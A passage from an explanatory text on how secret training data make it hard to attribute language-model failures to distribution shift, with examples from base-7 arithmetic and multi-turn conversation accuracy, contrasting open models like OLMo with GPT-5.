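If the developer keeps the training data secret, even an obvious failure is hard to attribute to distribution shift, because an outside tester can observe Q but not P. A model could do poorly at base-7 arithmetic because it saw few examples or because the arithmetic is difficult, and it could do well because it learned general rules or because it trained on thousands of practice problems.

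Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) recommend in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that researchers identify how a lack of information about a model could undermine their conclusions, explain what they did about it, and justify their choice of model. For a claim about distribution shift, the missing information includes the training data, and in a commercial product it may also include hidden instructions or filters that change the model's answers.

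The loss in multi-turn conversations still has competing explanations. Kamath and colleagues attribute it to a lack of such conversations in training, while *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes it to a mismatch between what the user means and what the model understands. Training on split tasks helps, but this doesn't settle the question, because the training could also teach a model to interpret users better. A more direct test would check whether models trained on fewer multi-turn conversations lose more accuracy. Anyone could count those conversations for OLMo, whose training data are public, but only OpenAI could count them for GPT-5.
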